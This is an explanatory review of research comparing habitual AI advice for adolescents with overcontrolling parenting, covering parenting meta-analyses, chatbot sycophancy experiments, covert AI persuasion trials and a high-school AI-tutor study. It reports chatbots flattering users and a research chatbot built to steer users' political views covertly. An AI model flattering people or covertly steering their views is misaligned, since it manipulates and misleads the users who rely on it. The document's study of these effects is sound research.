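| Uptake of advice | Share of disagreements in round two in which the pupil switches to the AI's answer | Whether switching was wise |
| Telling good advice from bad | Share of good advice followed and of own right answers kept in round two | How the pupil manages without advice |
| Unaided performance | Right answers in round one | Whether using AI caused a low score |
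| Willingness to decide alone | Share of choices in round three made without asking | Whether those who ask do so from doubt or convenience |

The third round is meant to distinguish self-doubt from reasonable reliance on the advisor. A pupil who consults an advisor that is usually right does not necessarily lack confidence, but she has less reason to keep asking once she learns that she is at least as accurate. She might only want to save effort, so the experimenters should also ask her to rate her reasons for asking, as the Belgian researchers did with reasons for relying on parents. The two LLM-D12 statements about confidence and unease would also be useful.

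Suppose Ruth gets 15 of 20 choices right in the first round, as many as most pupils her age, but asks the AI before 19 of the 20 choices in the third. Daniel gets 10 right in the first round and asks before 8 choices in the third. The full results suggest that Ruth needs confidence and Daniel needs practice, whereas a count of requests alone would suggest that Ruth is the one with the problem. The results do not yet show that Daniel is dependent, because he may never have learned to make such choices.

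Pupils can do worse without an AI advisor even if they do not depend on it. If the AI is right 85% of the time and a pupil is right 70% of the time on her own, she will get about 17 of 20 choices right by always following it and about 14 without it. The difference would be the same if she had first used a chatbot that day. Researchers therefore need to compare regular users with similar pupils who seldom ask AI for advice, and to test both groups more than once.

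The timing of those tests matters because adolescents' skills are still growing. If regular users get 12 choices right at both the start and the end of a school year, while similar pupils who seldom ask for advice improve from 12 to 14, the regular users have missed that improvement even though their score hasn't fallen. Dependence that might show up as a decline in a study of adults could therefore appear in adolescents only as slower progress.

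Such a test would suit groups better than individuals. If a pupil has a 70% chance of getting each choice right, the standard deviation of her score over 20 choices is √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2. She could easily score 12 one week and 16 the next without any change in her ability. Averages over several hundred pupils would be much steadier, but a school that used the test to label one pupil as dependent would often be wrong.

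Choices made for invented people also leave out a pupil's own values. To include them, researchers could ask pupils to rank what matters to them in a school subject, then some weeks later give them advice that doesn't reflect the ranking. A pupil who had ranked enjoyment first but accepted a recommendation based only on salaries might be deferring to the advice, or she might have changed her mind, which is common at 15, so the researchers would have to ask her why she accepted it.

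## Overcontrolling parenting: what the studies show

Overcontrolling parenting means involvement and intervention beyond what a child's age calls for. Researchers also call it overparenting or helicopter parenting. The latter term comes from a 1990 handbook, which used it for parents who hover over young children and rescue them from trouble. If too much help harms young people, studies of this kind of parenting should find evidence of it, though the results may not apply to AI advisors.

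Suppose Nadia, the 15-year-old who is thinking of dropping physics, has a warm and involved mother. The mother asks how the lessons are going, says what she would do, and leaves the form to Nadia. An overcontrolling mother would ring the school and settle the matter herself. Psychological control means manipulating a child's thoughts and emotions by causing guilt or shame or by withdrawing affection. A mother who used it might refuse to speak to Nadia until she agreed to keep physics.

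Overcontrol often comes with affection. LeBlanc and Lyons (2022), in *Helicopter parenting during emerging adulthood*, describe helicopter parents as warm and highly responsive, and find no sign in earlier research that these parents use psychological control. The usual definitions of helicopter parenting also include good intentions, such as wanting the child to succeed. But questionnaires on helicopter parenting correlate with measures of psychological control about as strongly as they do with one another, so the distinction between the two is less clear in the data.

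### Sixteen questionnaires and no agreed definition

That overlap is one of several problems that Howard, Bota and Lamb (2026), in *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood*, found in how researchers measure overcontrol. They count at least 16 questionnaires and find no agreed definition. Every questionnaire's developers mention at least one of three things: involvement that limits the child's autonomy, stepping in to solve the child's problems, and deciding or doing things that the child should be able to manage. Yet the questionnaires also cover help with transport, looking for jobs on the child's behalf, and feeling like a bad parent when the child chooses badly. One has a set of statements about parents discussing their children's interests and giving advice. A mother could therefore score high because she chose her son's university, or because she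 often talks to him and drives him there.

Howard and colleagues described helicopter parenting to 1,222 people aged 18 to 25, most of them students, as doing things for young people that they can do for themselves, in ways that might keep them from becoming competent adults. Each participant then rated how well 10 of 54 behaviours from existing questionnaires fitted this description. The ratings varied widely, and participants thought that nearly half of the behaviours would count only if they happened often. They judged a behaviour a better fit when it seemed to come from a wish to control or a fear that the child would fail, and a worse fit when it seemed supportive. The ratings do not show whether the behaviours are harmful.

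Many of the questionnaires also describe things that few parents do. On one, the average score was 2.2 out of 7. When most people score near the bottom, a questionnaire can identify a few extreme families but is of little use for measuring how the others differ.

### How strong the links are

Most meta-analyses of overparenting have looked at distress. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, combined 52 studies of 20,357 people, with average ages from about 13 to 26. Internalising symptoms are forms of distress that people turn inward, such as worry and withdrawal. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health*, combined 44 studies of 21,607 people and included life satisfaction. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting*, a much larger meta-analysis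 of 126,423 people, compares psychological control, rather than overparenting, with autonomy support, which means helping in ways that offer choice, give reasons and take the other person's view seriously.

| Meta-analysis | Parents' behaviour | Outcome in the child | r | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ji | Overparenting | Depression | 0.15 | 2% |
| Zhang and Ji | Overparenting | Anxiety | 0.14 | 2% |
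| Zhang and Ji | Overparenting | Internalising symptoms | 0.19 | 4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Overparenting | Depression | 0.20 | 4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Overparenting | Anxiety | 0.16 | 3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Overparenting | Life satisfaction | 0.09 | 1% |
| *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* | Autonomy support | Well-being | 0.30 | 9% |
| *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* | Psychological control | Ill-being | 0.26 | 7% |

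The links with overparenting are weak. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.15, about 55% of the more controlled half of young people have above-average depression scores, compared with 45% of the less controlled half. Young people with more controlling parents were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, which is hard to explain if controlling parenting is simply harmful.

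Even an r of 0.15 may not describe most of the studies. Howard and colleagues note that only 22% of the individual results in Zhang and Ji's analysis differed reliably from zero. A study of 390 people, the average size in the analysis, would detect a true correlation of 0.15 more than 80% of the time, so a minority of strong results may be raising the average. Howard and colleagues also think the average is too high because studies that find no link are less likely to be published. But when Hu and colleagues corrected their own result on anxiety for missing studies, it rose from 0.16 to 0.19.

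Psychological control is more strongly linked to distress than overparenting is. Pressure may therefore do more harm than excessive help does, although the figures come from different studies with different measures. Autonomy support and psychological control are also distinct rather than simple opposites, so a parent who never manipulates a child may still offer little choice. Autonomy support still correlated with well-being (r = 0.26) when researchers held psychological control constant, and psychological control still correlated with ill-being (r = 0.20) when they held autonomy support constant.

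*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) combined 111 results from 53 studies of emerging adults, people aged roughly 18 to 25. Those with helicopter parents had more internalising problems, adjusted less well to academic life, and had lower self-efficacy (belief that they can do what a situation requires) and weaker regulatory skills (the skills used to manage their own behaviour and feelings). The links were small to moderate. Of the outcomes in these meta-analyses, self-efficacy and self-regulation come closest to decision-making, but people can regulate themselves well and still overlook their best option.

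Very little of the evidence concerns people of school age. Cui, Hong and Jiao (2022), in *Overparenting and Emerging Adult Development*, reviewed 74 studies of emerging adults, of which 65 sampled college students, 58 were American and 70 were cross-sectional. Hu and colleagues found a weaker link between overparenting and anxiety in adolescents (r = 0.11) than in adults (r = 0.18), as one would expect if control hurts more when people are ready for independence. Zhang and Ji found no such difference. Of the five samples of children and adolescents that Hu and colleagues list, four were Chinese and one was Italian, so the difference they found could reflect culture rather than age.

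### Sixteen fortnights in Hong Kong

Wang, Boele and colleagues (2025) studied changes within families in *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being*. They followed 350 first-year students (average age 18.2) at a Hong Kong university. From September 2020 to April 2021, the students answered a five-minute phone survey every two weeks, 16 in all, and few missed any. All lived at home because of pandemic rules.

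Each time, students rated how often their mother had done 11 things, such as trying to solve a problem before they had even met it. They also rated their moods and how far their needs for autonomy, relatedness and competence were satisfied. One of the two autonomy statements was "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake", which concerns volition rather than independence. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

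N(t) − N̄ = c × [N(t−1) − N̄] + b × [H(t−1) − H̄] + e

N is the satisfaction of a need, H is the mother's helicopter parenting, and a bar marks the student's own average. The fortnight is t, c is how much of an earlier high or low carries over, and e is everything else. The number of interest is b, which is negative if a need is less satisfied after a fortnight of unusually heavy control. The table gives the change in each need, on a six-point scale, for a one-point rise in helicopter parenting on a five-point scale. The last column gives the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model.

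| Need | Change in the same fortnight | Change two weeks later | 95% range for the later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.002 | −0.043 | −0.082 to −0.005 |
| Relatedness | 0.052 | −0.045 | −0.084 to −0.007 |
| Competence | 0.028 | −0.034 | −0.073 to 0.003 |

Students felt slightly less free two weeks after their mothers had been more controlling than usual. They felt closer to people at first and less close later. Wang and colleagues suggest that students initially welcome the support and then begin to wonder whose needs it serves.

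Wang and colleagues conclude that helicopter parenting reduced autonomy and relatedness but not competence, but their study gives no good reason to think that competence was spared. The ranges for the three needs are almost the same, and the one for competence only just includes zero. PsyPost's *Helicopter parenting and competence frustration* describes research in which helicopter parenting seemed to harm college students by stifling their sense of competence as well as their autonomy. That research compared students with one another, so it does not establish what happens within a family.

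All of these effects are tiny, and the effects on mood are even smaller. For each point that students' sense of autonomy fell below its usual level, they reported negative feelings 0.027 points higher on a five-point scale two weeks later. A one-point rise in helicopter parenting would therefore add about 0.001 points (0.043 × 0.027) to negative feelings a month later. Wang and colleagues found no overall effect on mood after four weeks. Within the same two-week period, more control was associated with both more positive feelings (β = 0.12) and more negative feelings (β = 0.13), perhaps because students were relieved to have a problem solved but annoyed at the intrusion.

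Wang and colleagues argue that small effects could build up over months or years. That is possible, but in the only longer test they report with these families, helicopter parenting did not predict changes in educational identity (how people's studies contribute to their sense of who they are) three months later. The test relied on mothers' general impressions of their own parenting, so it may have missed an effect that the fortnightly questions would have detected.

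The researchers also split helicopter parenting into four parts. Students felt less autonomy after their mothers had given more advice and managed their feelings more than usual, and after they had solved more problems in advance. Students felt less relatedness after their mothers had emphasised grades more, while checking up on students had no effect on any need. Three of the 12 combinations of behaviour and need showed an effect, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

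The finding on advice is suggestive, but it came from an exploratory analysis. The four questions behind it covered both advice and managing feelings, so either could be responsible. One asked how often the mother "made suggestions to help you get things accomplished", but not whether the student had wanted them. Requested advice may affect students differently from unrequested advice.

### Do anxious children draw more control?

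Parents may step in because a child is already struggling. If Ruth, who no longer trusts her own judgement, had panicked over choices since she was small, her parents might have started choosing for her to spare her the distress. Overcontrol and anxiety would then occur together even if the control did no harm.

Leung (2021), in *Overparenting, Parent-Child Conflict and Anxiety among Chinese Adolescents*, tested both directions with pupils from 14 Hong Kong secondary schools. The pupils were 12 or 13 on average at the start, and 1,074 of them answered all three surveys, the last in their fourth year of secondary school. Leung expected conflict between mother and child to connect control with anxiety, whichever came first:

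Control first: more control → more conflict (β = 0.11) → more anxiety (β = 0.06)

Anxiety first: more anxiety → more conflict (β = 0.06) → more control (β = 0.05)

Both chains were statistically significant, but neither explains much. Multiplying the coefficients along each chain gives an indirect effect of 0.007 when control comes first and 0.003 when anxiety does. The simple correlation between mothers' control at the start and anxiety at the end was 0.09, nearly the same as the 0.10 between anxiety at the start and mothers' control at the end. Fathers' control did not predict later anxiety. Zhang and Ji cite a study of emerging adults in which distress also came before overparenting, so causation probably runs both ways.

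The fortnightly study separated changes within a family from lasting differences between families, which Leung's analysis did not. Its results therefore can't be explained by, for example, a student having always been anxious. They could still be explained by events that affect mother and student together. An approaching exam might make a mother more watchful and leave her daughter feeling less free, even if the daughter hardly noticed the watching.

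Another problem is that in most of these studies, the same young person describes both their parents and their own state of mind. Someone who is depressed may remember ordinary concern as interference. Wang and colleagues could check this because they also questioned the mothers. Across families, mothers' and students' accounts of the mothers' behaviour correlated only moderately (r = 0.38), and within families, they hardly agreed on when the mother had been more controlling than usual (r = 0.12).

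When Wang and colleagues used the mothers' reports, helicopter parenting still preceded more negative feelings in the students. But whether the students' needs were met no longer explained the link, which weakens the case for self-determination theory's account of why control is harmful. Defenders of the theory can reply that whether a child's needs are met depends on how the child experiences a parent's behaviour, so the child's report is the right one to use. The mothers' reports make it less likely that the link with negative feelings comes entirely from unhappy students judging their parents harshly.

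### Control that feels like care

Hwang, Jung and colleagues (*Can helicopter parenting be beneficial for parent–child relationships?*, 2023) found that students with strong helicopter parenting reported closer relationships with their parents than students with little of it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They surveyed 441 students at an American university and 217 at a Korean one, and the result was the same in both countries. They sorted students by their answers to five statements about each parent, such as "My mother makes important decisions for me."

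Parents' closeness and pressure can have opposite effects on their children. Lee and Kang (2018), in *Perceived Helicopter Parenting and Korean Emerging Adults’ Psychological Adjustment*, tried to explain the mixed results by examining parents' affection separately from the pressure of their career expectations. A mother who arranges her son's internships may make him feel both loved and trapped, and studies could find benefit, harm or no effect depending on which feeling is stronger in the families they sample.

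Culture may affect that balance. In the studies that Hu and colleagues combined, people with more controlling parents were more satisfied with their lives in non-Western countries (r = 0.15) but not in Western ones. One explanation is that young people who grow up with strong ideals of family duty see close involvement as a sign of love. But the "non-Western" group included countries as different as China, Korea, Turkey and the Maldives, so the result is weak evidence about any one culture. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and Ji found reliable cultural differences for depression and anxiety. Overparenting may therefore be more welcome in some places but just as closely linked to depression and anxiety.

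None of this shows whether these young people can decide for themselves. A student whose mother makes his important decisions may be fond of her and content with his life but have had little practice making such decisions himself.

### What is known about deciding

Very little of this research tests decision-making skill. The closest study is by LeBlanc and Lyons, who surveyed 491 students at a Canadian university, aged 20 on average, about their parents and careers. Career adaptability is a set of strengths for managing one's working life, such as planning ahead and taking responsibility for decisions. The table gives β for helicopter parenting where it differed reliably from zero.

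| What LeBlanc and Lyons measured | Example of what students rated | β |
|---|---|---|
| Career adaptability | How good they are at making decisions about themselves | −0.11 |
| Exploring careers in depth | Working out their strongest talents | −0.11 |
| Exploring careers broadly | Learning about various jobs | none |
| Having chosen a career | Knowing what kind of work is best for them | none |
| Identifying with that choice | Expecting the career to meet personal goals | none |
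| Career self-doubt | Doubting that they will find a career that suits them | 0.22 |
| Flexibility | Expecting their interests to change | none |

LeBlanc and Lyons found that students with more controlling parents were as likely as others to have settled on a career, but had explored less deeply and doubted themselves more. When they grouped the students by their pattern of answers, the group that reported the most controlling parents, about 9% of the sample, had committed to a career but kept exploring and doubting. These students seem to have found it hard to stop reopening the question, which is part of deciding well.

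The study measured none of this directly. Students rated their own strengths, and a student who doubts herself will probably rate hers low even if she chooses well. The survey was also cross-sectional, so parents may have become more involved because their children could not settle on a career. LeBlanc and Lyons mention earlier research that came closer to testing behaviour, in which young people with helicopter parents tended to rely on others to solve imagined problems at work. That suggests these young people habitually turn to others, but it does not show whether they would have solved the problems badly alone.

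Luebbe and colleagues (2016), in *Dimensionality of Helicopter Parenting and Relations to Emotional, Decision-Making, and Academic Functioning*, measured decision-making style, or how people usually make decisions, in 377 people aged 17 to 30. Those with helicopter parents did worse, but those whose parents sought information about their lives without the other helicopter behaviours did better. Howard and colleagues describe a more recent study with a similar split, in which limiting young people's autonomy predicted more trouble managing emotions and seeking information predicted less trouble. Parents who ask about a decision leave it with the young person, who may have to think it through to answer. Parents may also find it easier to hold back from deciding for children who already choose sensibly.

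## Is an AI advisor like an overcontrolling parent?

If parents can harm young people by deciding too much for them, a chatbot that adolescents consult about every choice might do the same. The comparison amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overcontrolling help harms young people's autonomy and decision-making skill.
2. It does so by taking over decisions that they could make themselves.
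3. Habitual AI advice takes over the same decisions.
4. Habitual AI advice will therefore do similar harm.

The parenting studies support the first premise only weakly, since the effects were small and hardly any studies tested decision-making skill. So even an AI advisor exactly like an overcontrolling parent might not noticeably harm most adolescents. But the resemblance is only partial, so the argument depends on which feature of overcontrol is harmful and whether AI advice shares that feature.

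### Why overcontrol might do harm

When Nadia's overcontrolling mother rings the school about physics, she takes over a decision. She may also put pressure on Nadia, suggest that she can't manage, and lose her trust. Most questionnaires combine these in one score. *Parenting Under Pressure*, a study of mothers and fathers, combined premature problem-solving with invading the child's privacy. The questionnaire Leung gave pupils in Hong Kong also covers booking too many tutorials, which a chatbot won't do, though it might solve a problem too early.

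Pressure is a strong rival to missed practice as an explanation, since psychological control is more closely linked with distress than overparenting is. *The Effects of Maternal and Paternal Helicopter Parenting* (Sendrick, Saldanha and colleagues, 2018) linked mothers' helicopter parenting to lower autonomy and competence in emerging adults, but fathers' only to lower autonomy. If missed practice were the main problem, competence should suffer whichever parent took over, so the result for fathers fits pressure slightly better. A chatbot can't pressure Nadia by stopping her allowance or refusing to speak to her. It might still prolong Ruth's anxiety about making decisions by relieving it each time, even if it didn't cause that anxiety.

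Help can also suggest to children that they are incapable. In *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) ran three experiments with 619 children aged 7 to 9 in the Netherlands. In the version at a science museum, children tried six puzzles on a laptop, and all were told that they had got three right. A recorded voice then said that a researcher had decided whether they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help with the next puzzle, although the choice was actually random.

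Across the three experiments, children who received the answer rated their ability at the puzzles 0.32 points lower, on a six-point scale, than children who received no help. Those who received a hint rated it 0.29 points lower. Both groups also felt more in need of help, by 0.81 and 0.72 points respectively. In one experiment, children who had received either kind of help then chose easier tasks, but they did not give up sooner.

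Giving children the answer didn't lower their confidence more than giving them a hint, even though a hint leaves the child to solve the puzzle. The message that an adult thought they needed help therefore seems to have mattered more than having the task taken over. Part of the difference in confidence between these children and the others may be a boost to the others, who heard that the researcher thought they needed no help. The experiments don't show that taking over is harmless, because the children were helped with only one puzzle and so missed little practice.

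A chatbot doesn't tell users that they need help before giving it. Sierksma and Brummelman leave open whether children react the same way to requested and unrequested help. A teenager who notices that she asks a chatbot before every choice might still conclude that she can't manage, even if no one tells her so.

Loss of trust could do harm more slowly. A pupil whose mother rings the school may stop telling her mother things, and then miss conversations in which the pupil would have had to explain and defend a choice. Leung's finding that control preceded slightly more conflict is consistent with this. A chatbot is unlikely to cause a family quarrel by giving advice, but adolescents could miss the same kind of conversation if they felt they no longer needed to talk to anyone else.

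There is some evidence that taking over a child's decisions is harmful in itself. In the fortnightly study of Hong Kong students, those whose mothers had solved more problems in advance than usual felt less autonomy two weeks later. *Dimensionality of Helicopter Parenting and Relations to Emotional, Decision-Making, and Academic Functioning* found better decision-making among children of parents who only ask questions, but this is less help here because such parents neither take over nor apply much pressure. It is plausible that overcontrol does harm by taking over decisions, but nobody has isolated this effect from the alternatives. To the extent that pressure is responsible, the parenting results have little bearing on AI.

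### Which decisions AI advice takes over

Asking a chatbot for advice is in some respects more like asking a well-informed friend than living with an overcontrolling parent. A chatbot usually gives advice only when asked, whereas an overcontrolling parent decides when to step in, so an adolescent using a chatbot still chooses which decisions to share. She can also ignore the answer without an argument, and she still has to do things like handing in forms herself.

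Other differences make it easier to hand decisions to a chatbot than to a parent. Parents sleep, go to work and get tired of questions, and they may want to know why their daughter is asking. A chatbot is available in private at midnight and can give a fluent, complete answer within seconds. Few 15-year-olds would ask their mothers thirty times a day what to wear or how to reply to a message, and most mothers wouldn't answer every time. An adolescent can therefore hand over far more decisions to a chatbot than an overcontrolling parent could take over.

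The decisions adolescents bring to chatbots also differ from those that overcontrolling parents make. Many concern matters that parents often leave to the adolescent, such as clothes and friends. Even a parent who chooses a son's university may not know what he writes to his girlfriend. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, in which 42% of adolescents had used chatbots for purposes related to friendship and 19% for romantic relationships.

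The decisions that habitual AI advice takes over only partly overlap with those an overcontrolling parent takes over. This does not make AI advice safer, because small everyday choices may be the best way to practise making decisions. An adolescent with a controlling mother could still practise on the choices she overlooked, but one who consulted a chatbot about everything would have to choose not to ask it in order to practise.

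### The indulgent parent

An AI advisor may be more like an indulgent parent, who takes the child's side and seldom objects. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or flatter them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are to blame. Forum members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

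Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, a live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot's sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice, compared with disapproving advice, in points on seven-point scales.

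| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Willingness to ask the same advisor again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds, but still large for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after disapproving advice. A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered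 the advisor objective, which is a reason to worry about teenagers who regard a chatbot as neutral.

The paper's title refers to dependence, but the experiments measured only people's intention to rely on the chatbot. Participants rated how likely they were to use the same advisor for similar questions, and in the live experiment the ratings were 13% higher after sycophantic advice. This doesn't show that anyone would decide worse without the chatbot. The experiments also had no neutral advisor, so some of the difference may reflect people's reluctance to go back to a chatbot that had condemned their behaviour, rather than an attraction to flattery.

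*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those given a chatbot rated how inclined they were to seek advice from it and from friends and family. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. So sycophancy seems to attract people in its own right, though much less than the comparison with a disapproving chatbot suggested.

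In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. Another experiment tested how using a chatbot affects conversations with other people. After one session, participants who had used a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough than those who had used a neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but enjoyed that time slightly less.

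It is less clear whether flattery leads people to hand over more of their judgement over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people asked an AI to interpret or judge personal matters that have no factual answer. Over three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI made such requests increasingly often (r = 0.62 between time and use). The rise among users of a balanced AI was smaller and could have been due to chance (r = 0.40). But a direct test found no difference between the two trends, so the increase may have come from familiarity with the chatbot rather than flattery.

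Indulgence threatens different skills from overcontrol. If a chatbot tells Nadia that her plan to drop physics is brave and sensible, she has still made the plan herself, but she has missed an objection she hadn't thought of and some practice in foreseeing consequences and judging advice. Indulgence and overcontrol should also have opposite effects on confidence. Students with controlling parents doubted themselves more in the Canadian survey, whereas the adults in these experiments became surer they were right. Ruth might welcome some of that confidence, but it would not improve her judgement.

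Adolescents may be at greater risk than adults because they are still learning how to handle disagreement. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues worry that teenagers used to constant validation will expect it from friends and partners. Susana Ortega, a high-school student who worked with them, told the university that AI is "programmed to like you" and that people learn nothing without obstacles. Their argument is based on what is known about adolescence rather than on a test of how chatbots affect it.

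### Steering without authority

A chatbot cannot enforce its advice as a parent can, but people may follow it anyway. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people who talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also describes an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly, which suggests that they don't follow AI advice blindly.

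*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people who had not asked for its opinion. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

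Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, a shift that could easily have been chance. One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The subject rarely came up on its own, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even among people who encountered the arguments because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark therefore seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

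These results are reassuring about hidden propaganda but less so about personal advice. An adolescent who asks whether to drop physics has raised the subject herself and wants an answer. Her situation is closer to that of participants in a smaller experiment, whom Velez and colleagues paid during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

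All the participants were adults, and they were giving views on social media or basic income, not making decisions about their own lives. People may be harder to influence on matters they know well, or easier to influence when they are worried and want someone to tell them what to do. Still, the experiments show that a chatbot can influence people even though it has no power over them, especially in long discussions. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a chatbot advises every undecided pupil to keep their options open, many may stay in physics who would have left if they had weighed the choice themselves.

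### Adolescents with controlling parents

For some adolescents, an AI advisor may create more room to decide. If Nadia's mother is the kind who rings the school, Nadia can't mention that she is thinking of dropping physics without losing control of the decision. With a chatbot, she could find out which courses dropping it would rule out, work out what she wants and rehearse what to say before telling her mother. The advice would then replace her mother's judgement more than her own. The chatbot is useful to her because it is private, though privacy also makes it easy to consult one too often.

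The evidence for this is thin. Arizona State University reports that Ha and colleagues see benefits for teenagers who have trouble getting support elsewhere, such as those who are disabled, LGBTQIA+ or living in rural areas. Having nobody to ask is a different problem from having a parent who interferes, although a private source of advice could help with both. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, and in a controlling family Nadia would probably not be giving up a thoughtful conversation.

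An adolescent who is used to having decisions made for her may also let the chatbot make them. Nadia might then escape her mother's pressure without getting any practice at making decisions herself, and she might never learn to tell her mother no. She could also now make some decisions in private that a parent ought to interfere with, such as starting a crash diet.

### What the comparison predicts

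Each explanation of how advice does harm leads to a different prediction about adolescents who regularly consult AI.

| Source of harm | What regular AI advice should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed practice | Slow the growth of unaided decision-making, even in adolescents who ask gladly | Regular users improve as much as similar adolescents who seldom ask |
| Pressure | Do little harm, except perhaps to those who ask out of anxiety | Those who ask gladly suffer as much as those who ask anxiously |
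| The message that one is incapable | Lower confidence mainly when advice arrives unasked, whether as a hint or an answer | Requested advice lowers confidence just as much |
| Fewer conversations with people | Harm those who stop discussing decisions with family and friends | Those who keep discussing them fare no better |
| Indulgence | Make adolescents surer of themselves and slower to see another side | Flattering and neutral advisors have the same effects |

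The analogy with overcontrolling parents depends on the prediction that adolescents who miss practice at making decisions improve less at it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some pupils an advisor that recommends a choice and others one that supplies only facts, then comparing how well the two groups decide unaided after a school year. If the prediction is right, pupils who received recommendations should have improved less, mainly on the kinds of decision they had asked about. If they used the advisor often and still improved as much as the other group, the analogy would fail, even if they had come to like asking for advice.

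Studying pupils with controlling parents would provide a further test. If AI advice harms adolescents by taking over their decisions, as parental control is thought to, using it should leave these pupils with even less practice at making decisions. If a private advisor instead gives them room to decide, they should gain more from it than pupils whose parents already let them decide.

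## Does using AI advice weaken the ability to decide?

People who get answers from an AI often do worse at the same kind of task when they no longer have it. However, the experiments that found this tested mathematics, reading and programming, mostly in adults. Neither these experiments nor the surveys on the subject tracked whether decision-making skill developed differently in adolescents who took AI advice and those who did not. The evidence that AI advice weakens adolescents' ability to decide is therefore indirect.

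In September 2026, Fan and colleagues reviewed research on young people's use of generative AI. Of the 46 studies with original data, 35 sampled university students and 8 included anyone under 18. Twenty-six were cross-sectional, four collected data at least twice, and only two were experiments. Fan and colleagues therefore describe their claims about children's development as an agenda for research rather than a finding. They did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed relevant studies. After consulting specialists in adolescence, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) similarly concluded in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that research on short- and long-term effects has fallen behind teenagers' adoption of chatbots.

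### An experiment in high-school mathematics

The strongest evidence on adolescents comes from a large high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

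The researchers varied only the practice period. One group of classes had the textbook and course notes. A second also had "GPT Base", a chat assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have been alike at the start. In the table, the scores for the AI groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

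| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor prevented nearly all of that loss. Students who used it scored more than twice as high during practice as those who had only books, but did no better on the exam.

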